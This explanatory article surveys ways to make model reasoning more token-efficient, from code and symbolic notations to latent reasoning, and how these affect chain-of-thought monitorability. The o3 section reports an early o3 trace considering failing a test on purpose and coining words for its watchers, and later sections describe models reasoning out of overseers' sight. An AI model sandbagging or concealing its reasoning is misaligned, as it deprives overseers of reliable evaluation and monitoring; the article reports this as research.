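Running code can help even when a problem isn't mainly computational, because it lets a model test its guesses. On the problems least suited to computation, Lin and Xu's model with Python solved about 9 percentage points more of them than the prose-only model when each had 256 attempts. The model with Python had also received extra training, so running code may not account for the whole difference.

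Developers can train models to do more of the work in code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a model that began an AIME problem by rewriting a + b + ab as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then used a series of programs to find and check the answer. But using code earlier doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Lin and Xu trained a model to write its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. The model ran more than twice as many programs per problem, but its accuracy on the AIME stayed about the same.

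## Could a shorthand or invented language work better?

People designed programming languages for computers, so a notation designed for a model's reasoning might suit it better than English. Small models trained to reason in compact symbols have used about a tenth as many tokens and kept most of their accuracy. But much of that reduction seems to come from leaving out unnecessary text, which a model can also do in English. Some models have also started using odd words that nobody taught them, but there is little evidence that these words make their reasoning more efficient.

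### Teaching a model to reason in symbols

In 1975, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an internal language of symbols, which philosophers call Mentalese. *ORION* (Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same name to a notation for models to reason in. Each step has an operation and an expression, such as `SET: w;`. The rules forbid ordinary words and any step that the solution doesn't need.

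One example appears to solve a puzzle about a clock. The puzzle is to find how long passes, after six o'clock, between the two moments when the hands are 110 degrees apart. The hands start 180 degrees apart and the minute hand gains 5.5 degrees on the hour hand every minute, so the angle after w minutes is the absolute value of 180 − 5.5w. The trace therefore continues with `EQ: abs(180 - 5.5*w) = 110;`. The expression inside the absolute value can be 110 or −110. The trace solves each case, which gives about 12.7 and 52.7 minutes, then subtracts one from the other and ends with `ANS: 40`.

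Tanmay and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write Mentalese solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems, then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models to imitate them. One model had already been trained on R1's outputs, and the other, DeepScaleR, was the same model with extra reinforcement learning. Imitation cut the average trace to under 160 tokens, but accuracy fell sharply, with DeepScaleR's average over six mathematics tests dropping from 49% to 14%. Tanmay and colleagues attribute the drop to the symbolic solutions proceeding without backtracking. Ordinary traces contain words such as "wait" and "but", where a model can notice a mistake and try something else.

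Reinforcement learning then restored most of the accuracy. In one version, only correct answers earned a reward. In another, shorter correct answers earned slightly more. When several attempts at a problem were correct, each of them earned

reward = 1 + 0.1 × (longest − length) / (longest − shortest)

where "longest" and "shortest" are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts. Correct attempts of 200, 300 and 600 tokens would earn 1.1, 1.075 and 1. If only one attempt is correct, it earns 1 however long it is. A model therefore has little reason to risk a wrong answer to save tokens. On a problem it always solves, though, training still makes the longest attempts less likely.

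Tanmay and colleagues report that their models used 4 to 16 times fewer tokens than the original R1-distilled model and kept 90–98% of its accuracy. The table below shows their results averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Reasoning and training | Accuracy | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled | Prose, original | 37.5% | 5,790 | 15,450 |
| R1-distilled | Prose, length reward | 41.5% | 3,440 | 8,300 |
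| R1-distilled | Mentalese, imitation only | 13.2% | 160 | 1,190 |
| R1-distilled | Mentalese, correctness reward | 36.8% | 440 | 1,180 |
| R1-distilled | Mentalese, length reward | 32.3% | 470 | 1,450 |
| DeepScaleR | Prose, original | 48.7% | 4,680 | 9,610 |
| DeepScaleR | Prose, length reward | 46.7% | 2,130 | 4,560 |
| DeepScaleR | Mentalese, imitation only | 13.5% | 120 | 900 |
| DeepScaleR | Mentalese, correctness reward | 37.3% | 440 | 1,190 |
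| DeepScaleR | Mentalese, length reward | 43.0% | 850 | 1,980 |

The imitation-only models look efficient because they failed quickly. They solved at most 1% of AIME problems, so retrying wouldn't have helped much. The most accurate Mentalese model reached 43.0% accuracy, which was higher than the original R1-distilled model but only 88% of the accuracy of DeepScaleR, the model it came from.

The original models were also at a disadvantage because the tests capped every attempt at about 8,000 tokens. The R1-distilled model averaged 7,481 tokens on the 2024 AIME, so many of its attempts probably ended before it reached an answer. With a higher limit, it would have been more accurate but used more tokens.

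### How much does the notation itself save?

When the models kept writing in prose, the length reward alone roughly halved their tokens per correct answer, and the R1-distilled model also became more accurate. In Mentalese, the same reward cut tokens per correct answer by 79% for DeepScaleR and 91% for the R1-distilled model.

The notation may not explain the whole difference, because Tanmay and colleagues also set different token limits during training. They allowed 8,000 tokens per attempt in prose and 2,000 in Mentalese, or 1,000 for the Mentalese models rewarded only for correct answers. Under the 1,000-token limit, the R1-distilled model used 92% fewer tokens per correct answer without any reward for brevity.

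These limits were necessary. When allowed 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the models drifted back to long prose, probably because some long attempts reached the right answer and earned a reward.

L1-Max, a version of DeepScaleR trained to keep to a token budget, gives an idea of what a tight limit can do without a special notation. On the same tests, it averaged about 300 tokens per attempt and 24.5% accuracy, or 1,240 tokens per correct answer. DeepScaleR used a similar 1,190 when it reasoned in Mentalese and was rewarded only for correct answers. It solved many more problems than L1-Max but used almost 50% more tokens per attempt. A fairer comparison, which Tanmay and colleagues don't report, would be to train DeepScaleR to imitate terse English solutions and then give it the same 1,000-token limit.

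Another way to isolate the effect of notation is to keep the English and change only the tokens. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) applied byte-pair encoding to a model's own reasoning traces and let merges cross the spaces between words, so that a stock phrase such as "Let me try" could become a single token. They added the 250 most frequent suitable phrases to the model's vocabulary as "supertokens", then trained the model to use them.

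A model should lose little by writing such phrases in one step, because their wording is easy to predict. After "Let me", for example, there are few likely continuations. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about the next token was 79% lower inside the longest phrases than in ordinary text.

Across three models and five mathematics tests, supertokens shortened traces by 8.1% on average. Training on the same data without supertokens changed the average length by less than 2%, so the supertokens account for nearly all of the reduction. Accuracy clearly fell in only one of the 15 comparisons, from 78.1% to 74.8% for an R1-distilled Llama model on MATH-500. The same training without supertokens also lowered that model's accuracy, to 75.2%, so the extra training probably caused most of the loss. Of the other 14 comparisons, 11 were too imprecise to rule out a change of two points.

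A model can also use up the saving by writing more text. On a set of Olympiad problems, 11.4% of the tokens the Llama model wrote were supertokens. Each supertoken replaces at least two ordinary tokens, so the same text would have taken at least 11% more tokens in the old vocabulary. Yet the traces were only 0.1% shorter than before, which means the model wrote at least 11% more text.

Supertokens can't come close to Mentalese's tenfold saving. Zhao and colleagues kept only phrases that made sense as units, but even without that restriction, 1,000 merges would have shortened the text by about 28%. So most of Mentalese's saving must come from leaving things out or replacing sentences with symbols.

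### Letting models design the notation

Researchers can also let models design the language. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) showed a model a few dozen solved problems and asked it to invent a symbolic language that would save tokens without weakening its reasoning. A card of 500 to 2,000 tokens describes each language's symbols, grammar and rules.

Pei and colleagues had models invent hundreds of languages and tried them on new problems. They picked the answers that were both correct and short, and asked the model to improve the languages used in them. The best languages passed unchanged into the next round. They describe the process as communication between agents, each of which is a separate run of a language model with its own examples. After five rounds, the model could pick one language for an easy question or combine several for a hard one. The model's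 parameters stayed the same throughout.

The successful languages left out most connecting prose and kept short operators, variable names, and markers for subgoals and checks. Pei and colleagues don't claim that these languages are independent of human ones, because the models already knew mathematical notation and common abbreviations.

They report that the invented languages used a sixth to a third as many tokens as ordinary reasoning. They also tested three prompts that ask for brief reasoning. Constrained chain of thought sets a length limit, Chain-of-Draft asks for rough notes, and Sketch-of-Thought asks for an outline, which can include some symbols. The table shows tokens per correct answer.

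| Method | Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B, AIME | R1-distilled 8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 946 | 9,770 | 3,890 |
| Constrained chain of thought | 466 | 8,110 | 2,440 |
| Chain-of-Draft | 448 | 8,960 | 2,290 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 332 | 6,370 | 2,360 |
| Invented languages | 230 | 4,510 | 1,990 |

On MATH-500, the best brief prompt achieved about 85% of the saving for both models. On the AIME it achieved 65%, so most of the benefit was available without inventing a shorthand or a language.

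The invented languages had a clearer advantage in accuracy. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the brief prompts lowered accuracy from 89.3% to between 81.5% and 83.8%, while the invented languages kept it at 89.4%. Extra attempts on hard questions don't seem to explain the difference, because when Pei and colleagues limited the smaller Qwen3-8B to one round, it still scored 86.2% with 134 tokens per problem, compared with 81.3% and 294 tokens for Sketch-of-Thought.

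However, the invented languages, unlike the brief prompts, had been through five rounds of selection on training problems. Brief English prompts refined in the same way might have done better too. Pei and colleagues did include a method that evolves English prompts, but it didn't select for brevity and saved few tokens.

The token counts also leave out the cards, which the model has to read. At GPT-5.3-Codex's prices, an output token costs as much as eight input tokens, so a 1,000-token card costs as much as 125 output tokens. On grade-school problems, the invented languages saved Qwen3-32B 125 output tokens per problem (216 − 91), so the card would cancel the whole saving. On MATH-500, they saved 639 per problem, so most of the saving would remain. Providers often charge less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, which would make the card cheaper.

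### Odd words in o3's reasoning

Nobody designed the vocabulary of o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 as a successor to o1. In a trace from the forum discussion *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, an early version of o3 considers failing a test on purpose and uses the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" in the middle of an otherwise understandable argument.

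In a March 2026 article for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how this vocabulary developed. They compared versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common during training, and they increasingly referred to whoever might be monitoring or grading the model, not to anything in the task. The researchers had to read a great many traces to notice this, because the words look like ordinary English.

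Another example is "Redwood", which o3 used more often than "OpenAI" in the five test scenarios. Redwood Research studies AI safety, but o3 seems to have used the name for many things related to deception, testing or safety. METR, which evaluates AI systems, noticed the same habit in GPT-5.

These words acquired their meanings while OpenAI was training o3 to solve problems. The long loops in which o3 repeats words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" seem to have a different origin. A researcher who has seen o3 from before and after safety training says the loops were much rarer before it.

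A word like "watchers" could save tokens if it replaces a phrase such as "the people or programs that may be checking this". But the saving would be small unless the model used such words constantly. If a 10,000-token trace contains 20 of them and each replaces six tokens with one, the trace is only about 1% shorter. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about oversight increased in one scenario while the traces stayed about the same length. They didn't test whether the new words improved accuracy.

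The vocabulary makes o3's reasoning harder to interpret, and a reader who recognizes every word may still misunderstand the argument. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers says the same trace can fit several incompatible explanations of why the model did something.

### Would stronger training produce a new language?

Researchers and other observers have debated this question on online forums since 2025. Those who expect new languages point out that a reward for correct answers doesn't favor English. Reinforcement learning can adjust billions of parameters, they argue, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way for a model to reason were also the way people write. One participant expects that if a society devoted itself to chess for 10,000 years, its language would change considerably. By the same reasoning, a well-trained model should at least coin words for useful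 ideas that English has no word for.

Critics reply that artificial languages haven't made people reason better. Lojban, for example, was an attempt at a less ambiguous language, but it hasn't played a part in any important scientific discovery. Calculus did involve new notation, but mathematicians added it to the languages they already used.

This comparison is only partly convincing. People may stick with a less efficient language because everyone around them speaks it. No one else has to understand a model's reasoning trace, unless its developers reward it for being readable. The calculus example also supports the weaker prediction that models will coin new terms and symbols while keeping most of their English.

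The critics' stronger argument is that reinforcement learning doesn't take a model far from where it started. It strengthens what the model already does in some attempts, and many versions of it, including the one in *ORION*, penalize the model for departing from its starting probabilities. Tanmay and colleagues had to teach Mentalese by imitation, and their models went back to prose when they had enough room for it. If reinforcement learning readily led models to compact languages, they should have easily kept one they had already learned. But these were small models trained for 1,500 steps, and a leading model's training may take it much further.

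Odd words could also spread without being useful, just as a Chinese word can when it happens to appear in a correct attempt. If a model happens to repeat "illusions" just before solving a problem, it may repeat the word more often afterwards. A few such habits may survive if nothing discourages them.

Meaningless words might even help, because they give the model more runs through its layers and could separate it from an unproductive line of thought. If so, they would help without belonging to any language, and almost any other filler might work as well.

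*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* offers some evidence that hard-to-read passages help models answer correctly. It reports that accuracy fell by 53% when models had to answer from traces cut off at a certain level of legibility. But cutting a trace short also gives the model less time to compute and may remove readable steps. Cutting readable traces to the same length would show how much of the loss comes from the shortening alone. The study also found more illegible text on harder questions, which could mean either that the text is a useful private language or that the model is struggling.

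Even text that looks compressed may not save tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty on length, and in long traces the model drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates words. One participant in the debate put some of these traces through a tokenizer. "Dog" took one token and the model's abbreviation "Dg" took two. A longer passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 written out in full. The model was probably imitating notes in its training data, whose authors abbreviated words to save typing. An efficient language for a model would have to suit its tokenizer.

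### Are readable traces the default?

Several people who have read many reasoning traces say that o3's are much stranger than those of DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok or Qwen models, some of which are more capable than o3. If strong training naturally led to new languages, most reasoning models should have odd vocabularies by now. This would suggest that o3's vocabulary is a peculiarity of how OpenAI trained it.

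In the study of illegible traces, which covers 14 models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a clear answer. Claude models' traces were more readable. Larger models tended to produce less readable traces than smaller ones trained in the same way. Some people who regularly use DeepSeek's models say they rarely see anything so strange, so the result may depend on the questions or on how the study measured legibility.

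Readable traces are also weak evidence about how models reason by default, because developers may have trained the models to produce them. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. A reward that depends on the trace could favor tidy English even if nobody intended that. A model first trained to imitate an earlier model's traces could inherit the style.

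This objection doesn't explain why o3's repetitive loops became more common with OpenAI's safety training. That training included examples of reasoning for o3 to imitate, which should have made its traces more conventional. Direct training on traces therefore doesn't always make them easier to read. And if any model's readable traces can be attributed to training that outsiders can't see, readable models can never count against the theory. A better test would be to train copies of one model with and without a strong length penalty, otherwise rewarding only correct answers, and compare their vocabularies.

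R1-Zero comes closest to such a test, because DeepSeek didn't reward it for keeping to one language. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese but doesn't seem to have come close to inventing its own language. However, it was also under little pressure to be brief.

More recent Claude models provide some evidence for the other side. Anthropic reports that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and uses more jargon. In a few training environments where the model worked for a long time, it also used invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

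Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces Anthropic's example of the model working on a card game. Arrows show where cards move, and short labels stand for columns and empty spaces. Belshaw considers this closer to compression than to a new language, and the notation resembles what a person might scribble while planning moves. But the passage also contains rows of skull emojis, a German swear word and a long scream in capital letters, none of which helps to keep track of the cards. The model seems to have developed both a useful shorthand and a good deal of clutter. Without a plain English version of the same reasoning, we can't tell whether the shorthand saved more tokens than the clutter used.

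## Does reasoning without words remove the question?

Even a compact shorthand uses tokens, but a model that reasons in its hidden states writes none, so it has no reasoning language to choose. The strongest models can now solve fairly hard problems this way. But they learn to do so from text, most of it in English, and this seems to affect how well they reason when a problem is written in another language.

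### How much more can a hidden state hold?

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 entries conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 3,900 tokens. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) calls it wasteful to reduce so much internal work to one token at a time.

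Most tokens are predictable, so they convey far less than 17 bits. A word that the model gave a 90% probability conveys 0.15 bits. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that a model uses nearly the same amount of computation on every token, although most tokens only keep the text fluent and a few require difficult planning.

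But a model may not use all of a hidden state's capacity. A photograph of the word "yes" can take up millions of bits, and many of the differences between two hidden states may likewise be too small to affect what later layers do. The model also computes each hidden state from text it has already read, so feeding the state back adds no new facts about the problem and can only keep the model from losing or repeating work.

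An ordinary model also keeps more than the token from one step to the next. When it computes the next token, each layer can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. The 17-bit limit applies to the last layers' results, which can reach the first layers only as a token.

Writing tokens also has advantages, such as removing small errors. If a hidden state is slightly off but still closest to "7", the model writes "7", and the next step starts from exactly the right digit. Without a token in between, the error carries over, and if each step enlarged it by 10%, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. But a model almost evenly split between 7 and 8 has to pick one when it writes.

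Tokens also make training easier. Models can learn from the many examples of reasoning that people have written in words, but there are no human examples of reasoning in hidden states. A model can also process all the tokens of a written solution in parallel during training, because it has them from the start. It has to compute fed-back hidden states one after another, because each depends on the one before.

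### Feeding hidden states back into the model

Hao and colleagues call their method Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". An ordinary model turns its last hidden state into a token, then takes that token as its next input. In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, in which each last hidden state directly becomes the next input. After a fixed number of these steps, another marker switches the model back to writing text.

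The model learns this in stages. It first trains on ordinary written solutions. In each later stage, one or more hidden states replace another written step, starting with the first. By the fourth stage, a three-step solution has only hidden states between the question and the answer. Training scores only the remaining text, so a hidden state has to help the model predict the text that follows but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

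Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using logic puzzles called ProsQA. Each puzzle lists relationships between made-up categories, and the model must find the chain of up to six steps that leads to the right conclusion. When GPT-2 wrote out its reasoning, it often invented relationships or followed a chain to the wrong conclusion. It was more accurate with Coconut, and its accuracy rose as hidden states replaced more of the written steps.

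This is probably because a hidden state can represent several options at once. If the starting category links to three others, a written trace usually follows one, whereas a hidden state can give some weight to all three, and later steps can reduce the weight of those that don't lead to the answer. Hao and colleagues compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

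The researchers designed the puzzles to require a lot of planning, which suits this kind of search. Hidden states also improved accuracy on grade-school mathematics, but the researchers claim an advantage over written reasoning only on certain logic tasks.

Later tests have also used fairly small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, on models with up to 4 billion parameters. CODI trains a model to give the right answer while matching the hidden states of another model that writes out its reasoning, so, like Coconut, it depends on written reasoning for training.

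### Repeating layers

A model can also do more computation without writing by running each token through the same layers several times. Geiping and colleagues built a model with eight layers. The first two turn the text into hidden states, the middle four form a block that can repeat, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The block starts from random numbers. On every pass, it combines its previous result with the output of the first two layers, so the question remains available throughout.

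With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training so that users could choose the number later. Unlike Coconut, the model needed no specially prepared solutions. They trained its 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens of text, with an emphasis on code and mathematics.

More passes improved its scores, up to roughly the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that scores on a test of common sense leveled off after about eight passes, while scores in grade-school mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

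Repeating layers can make the token count a misleading measure of computation. A token goes through 36 layers with eight passes and 132 with 32 passes, which takes about 3.7 times as much computation. The model would have to write 73% fewer tokens to keep the total the same. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each pass also adds delay, and that memory use grows because standard software stores separate data for every layer on every pass. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) counts it as an advantage that repeating layers doesn't lengthen the text, whereas written traces and Coconut's hidden states take up more positions as reasoning continues.

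Newer models tend to use far fewer passes. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, which runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass helped too little to justify the extra computation. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times.

A fair comparison has to give the ordinary model the same amount of computation. In September 2026, researchers made such a comparison with a design called SMELT, which runs the middle half of its layers twice but makes them narrower to compensate. They estimated that SMELT needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text as well as an ordinary model. This saving is useful but far smaller than the ratio of 3,900 in the capacity calculation.

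Raschka also describes a design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, which keeps the token and feeds the last hidden state back alongside it. This lets more information pass from the last layers to the first. In a model with a billion parameters, the design shortened reasoning traces on MATH500 without lowering accuracy, but the traces were no longer shorter after the model was also trained to follow instructions.

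### Do leading models use these designs?

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (September 2026) and other reports say that GPT-6 Astra uses repeated layers, or recurrent depth. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in its current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably repeats layers, but notes that OpenAI could have reached that depth by adding ordinary layers.

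Either way, Pachocki's statement implies a limit on how much Astra can work out between one token and the next. Another developer, Zhipu, has made this kind of depth a priority and completed its first experiments, according to a brokerage report cited by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Raschka doubts that repeated layers are the main cause. Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same accuracy, but Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results. A better model makes fewer mistakes that need correcting, so its traces can get shorter even if its design stays the same.

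### What do models work out before they write it?

Ordinary reasoning models also reach some answers before writing them. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 11 languages. It tested three Qwen models trained on R1's outputs, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and used translated opening words to keep each trace in the language of the question.

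After a model had written a full trace, they cut it off at various points, from the very beginning to the end, and made the model answer at once. They also checked whether the correct answer already appeared in the part that remained. At each cut, they calculated

share of answers that are correct × share of those correct answers not yet in the trace

and then averaged the results over the whole trace. For example, if a model answers 60% of the problems correctly from half a trace, and a quarter of those answers already appear in it, that cut contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The table shows the scores for five of the languages.

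| Language | 7B model, grade-school problems | 32B model, grade-school problems | 32B model, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is much weaker in languages with little training text, and that models depend more on writing out their reasoning in those languages. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Averaged over all the cuts, the 7B model was right 52% of the time in English and 10% in Swahili. Dividing the scores by these averages shows that the answer wasn't yet in the trace in about 73% of the correct English cases and 80% of the correct Swahili ones. The Swahili score is low mainly because the model rarely got the right answer.

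The score also depends on how early a model writes its answer. Nemotron-32B, which has the same base model as the 32B model in the table, scored only 0.11 in English on the grade-school problems, although it was more accurate. It often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and spent the rest checking it. It scored higher in Swahili, at 0.18.

On the AIME, the scores fell almost to zero in every language. Accuracy was lower, and the models also seem to have relied more on writing out their reasoning. In English, the 32B model was right 18% of the time, averaged over the cuts, but in about two-thirds of those cases the answer was already in the trace.

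Some early answers may come from memory, because the grade-school problems are public and the models may have seen them in training. To check, Liu and colleagues took problems that the models had solved without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each. In English, the 32B model still gave the old answer to 32% of them in at least one of ten attempts. The old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the changed problems, so 32% overstates how often the model relied on memory. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the model solved 81%. It seems to have memorized some answers and worked out many others.

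Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to look inside the models. The correct answer rose through the rankings in a similar way in every language, which suggests that the layers do similar work whatever language the trace is in. Hidden states for languages with a lot of training text, including Chinese and Russian, resembled the English ones more than Japanese or Telugu states did. German states stayed close to the English ones even when the model got the problem wrong, so a shared correct answer can't explain the resemblance.

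Liu and colleagues interpret this similarity to English as an English-centered path. But German would also resemble English if both led to the same neutral concepts. They also compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, but that average includes languages that models handle poorly, such as Swahili and Telugu, which could make English look more central than it is. The results are therefore consistent with either a neutral shared space or one closest to English.

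### Models now solve harder problems without a trace

Liu and colleagues' models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers how well leading models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve would take about six minutes.

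AIME contestants have an average of 12 minutes per problem. The comparison is rough because the AISI times are estimates for a particular kind of student, but it suggests that the near absence of latent reasoning on the AIME was a limit of those models, not of hidden states in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AISI post, found that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

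OpenAI studied why this is happening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has a lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without a trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that every leading developer should publish both measures.

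This means that developers can get more wordless reasoning without Coconut or repeated layers, by making a model better at predicting text, which they are trying to do anyway. Pachocki has also said that monitoring a model's reasoning is getting harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Wordless reasoning could save users many tokens, because a model that needs no trace generates only the answer, but nobody can read the reasoning to check it.

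### Does wordless reasoning escape English?

Hidden states can do things that English sentences do badly. A Coconut model can represent several possible reasoning steps at once. Geiping and colleagues found that when a question involved numbers, their model's hidden states sometimes moved in orbits from one pass to the next, which doesn't resemble a sentence in any language. They hope such models will also capture spatial and physical intuitions that people find hard to put into words.

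But none of these models learned to reason without text. Training for Coconut and CODI starts from written solutions. Models with repeated layers learn by predicting the next token, so training favors hidden states that lead to the right token. In an online discussion of Astra, someone who had experimented with Ouro reported that more than 95% of the time, it would have written the same token whichever pass it stopped after, so the extra passes seem to change only a few tokens.

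The training text as a whole is probably the main influence on which language a model's hidden reasoning is closest to, and English matters because there is so much of it. LLM-jp's middle layers often favored Japanese, so a model that learned to reason mostly from Japanese text might well have hidden reasoning closest to Japanese.

Wordless reasoning would still greatly reduce the number of extra tokens a less compact language requires. Suppose a question takes 300 tokens in English, the trace 5,000 and the answer 100, and another language needs twice as many tokens for the same content. Using that language throughout takes 10,800 tokens instead of 5,400. Without the trace, it takes 800 instead of 400, so the difference falls from 5,400 tokens to 400. Leaving out the trace wouldn't help the model understand the question, though.
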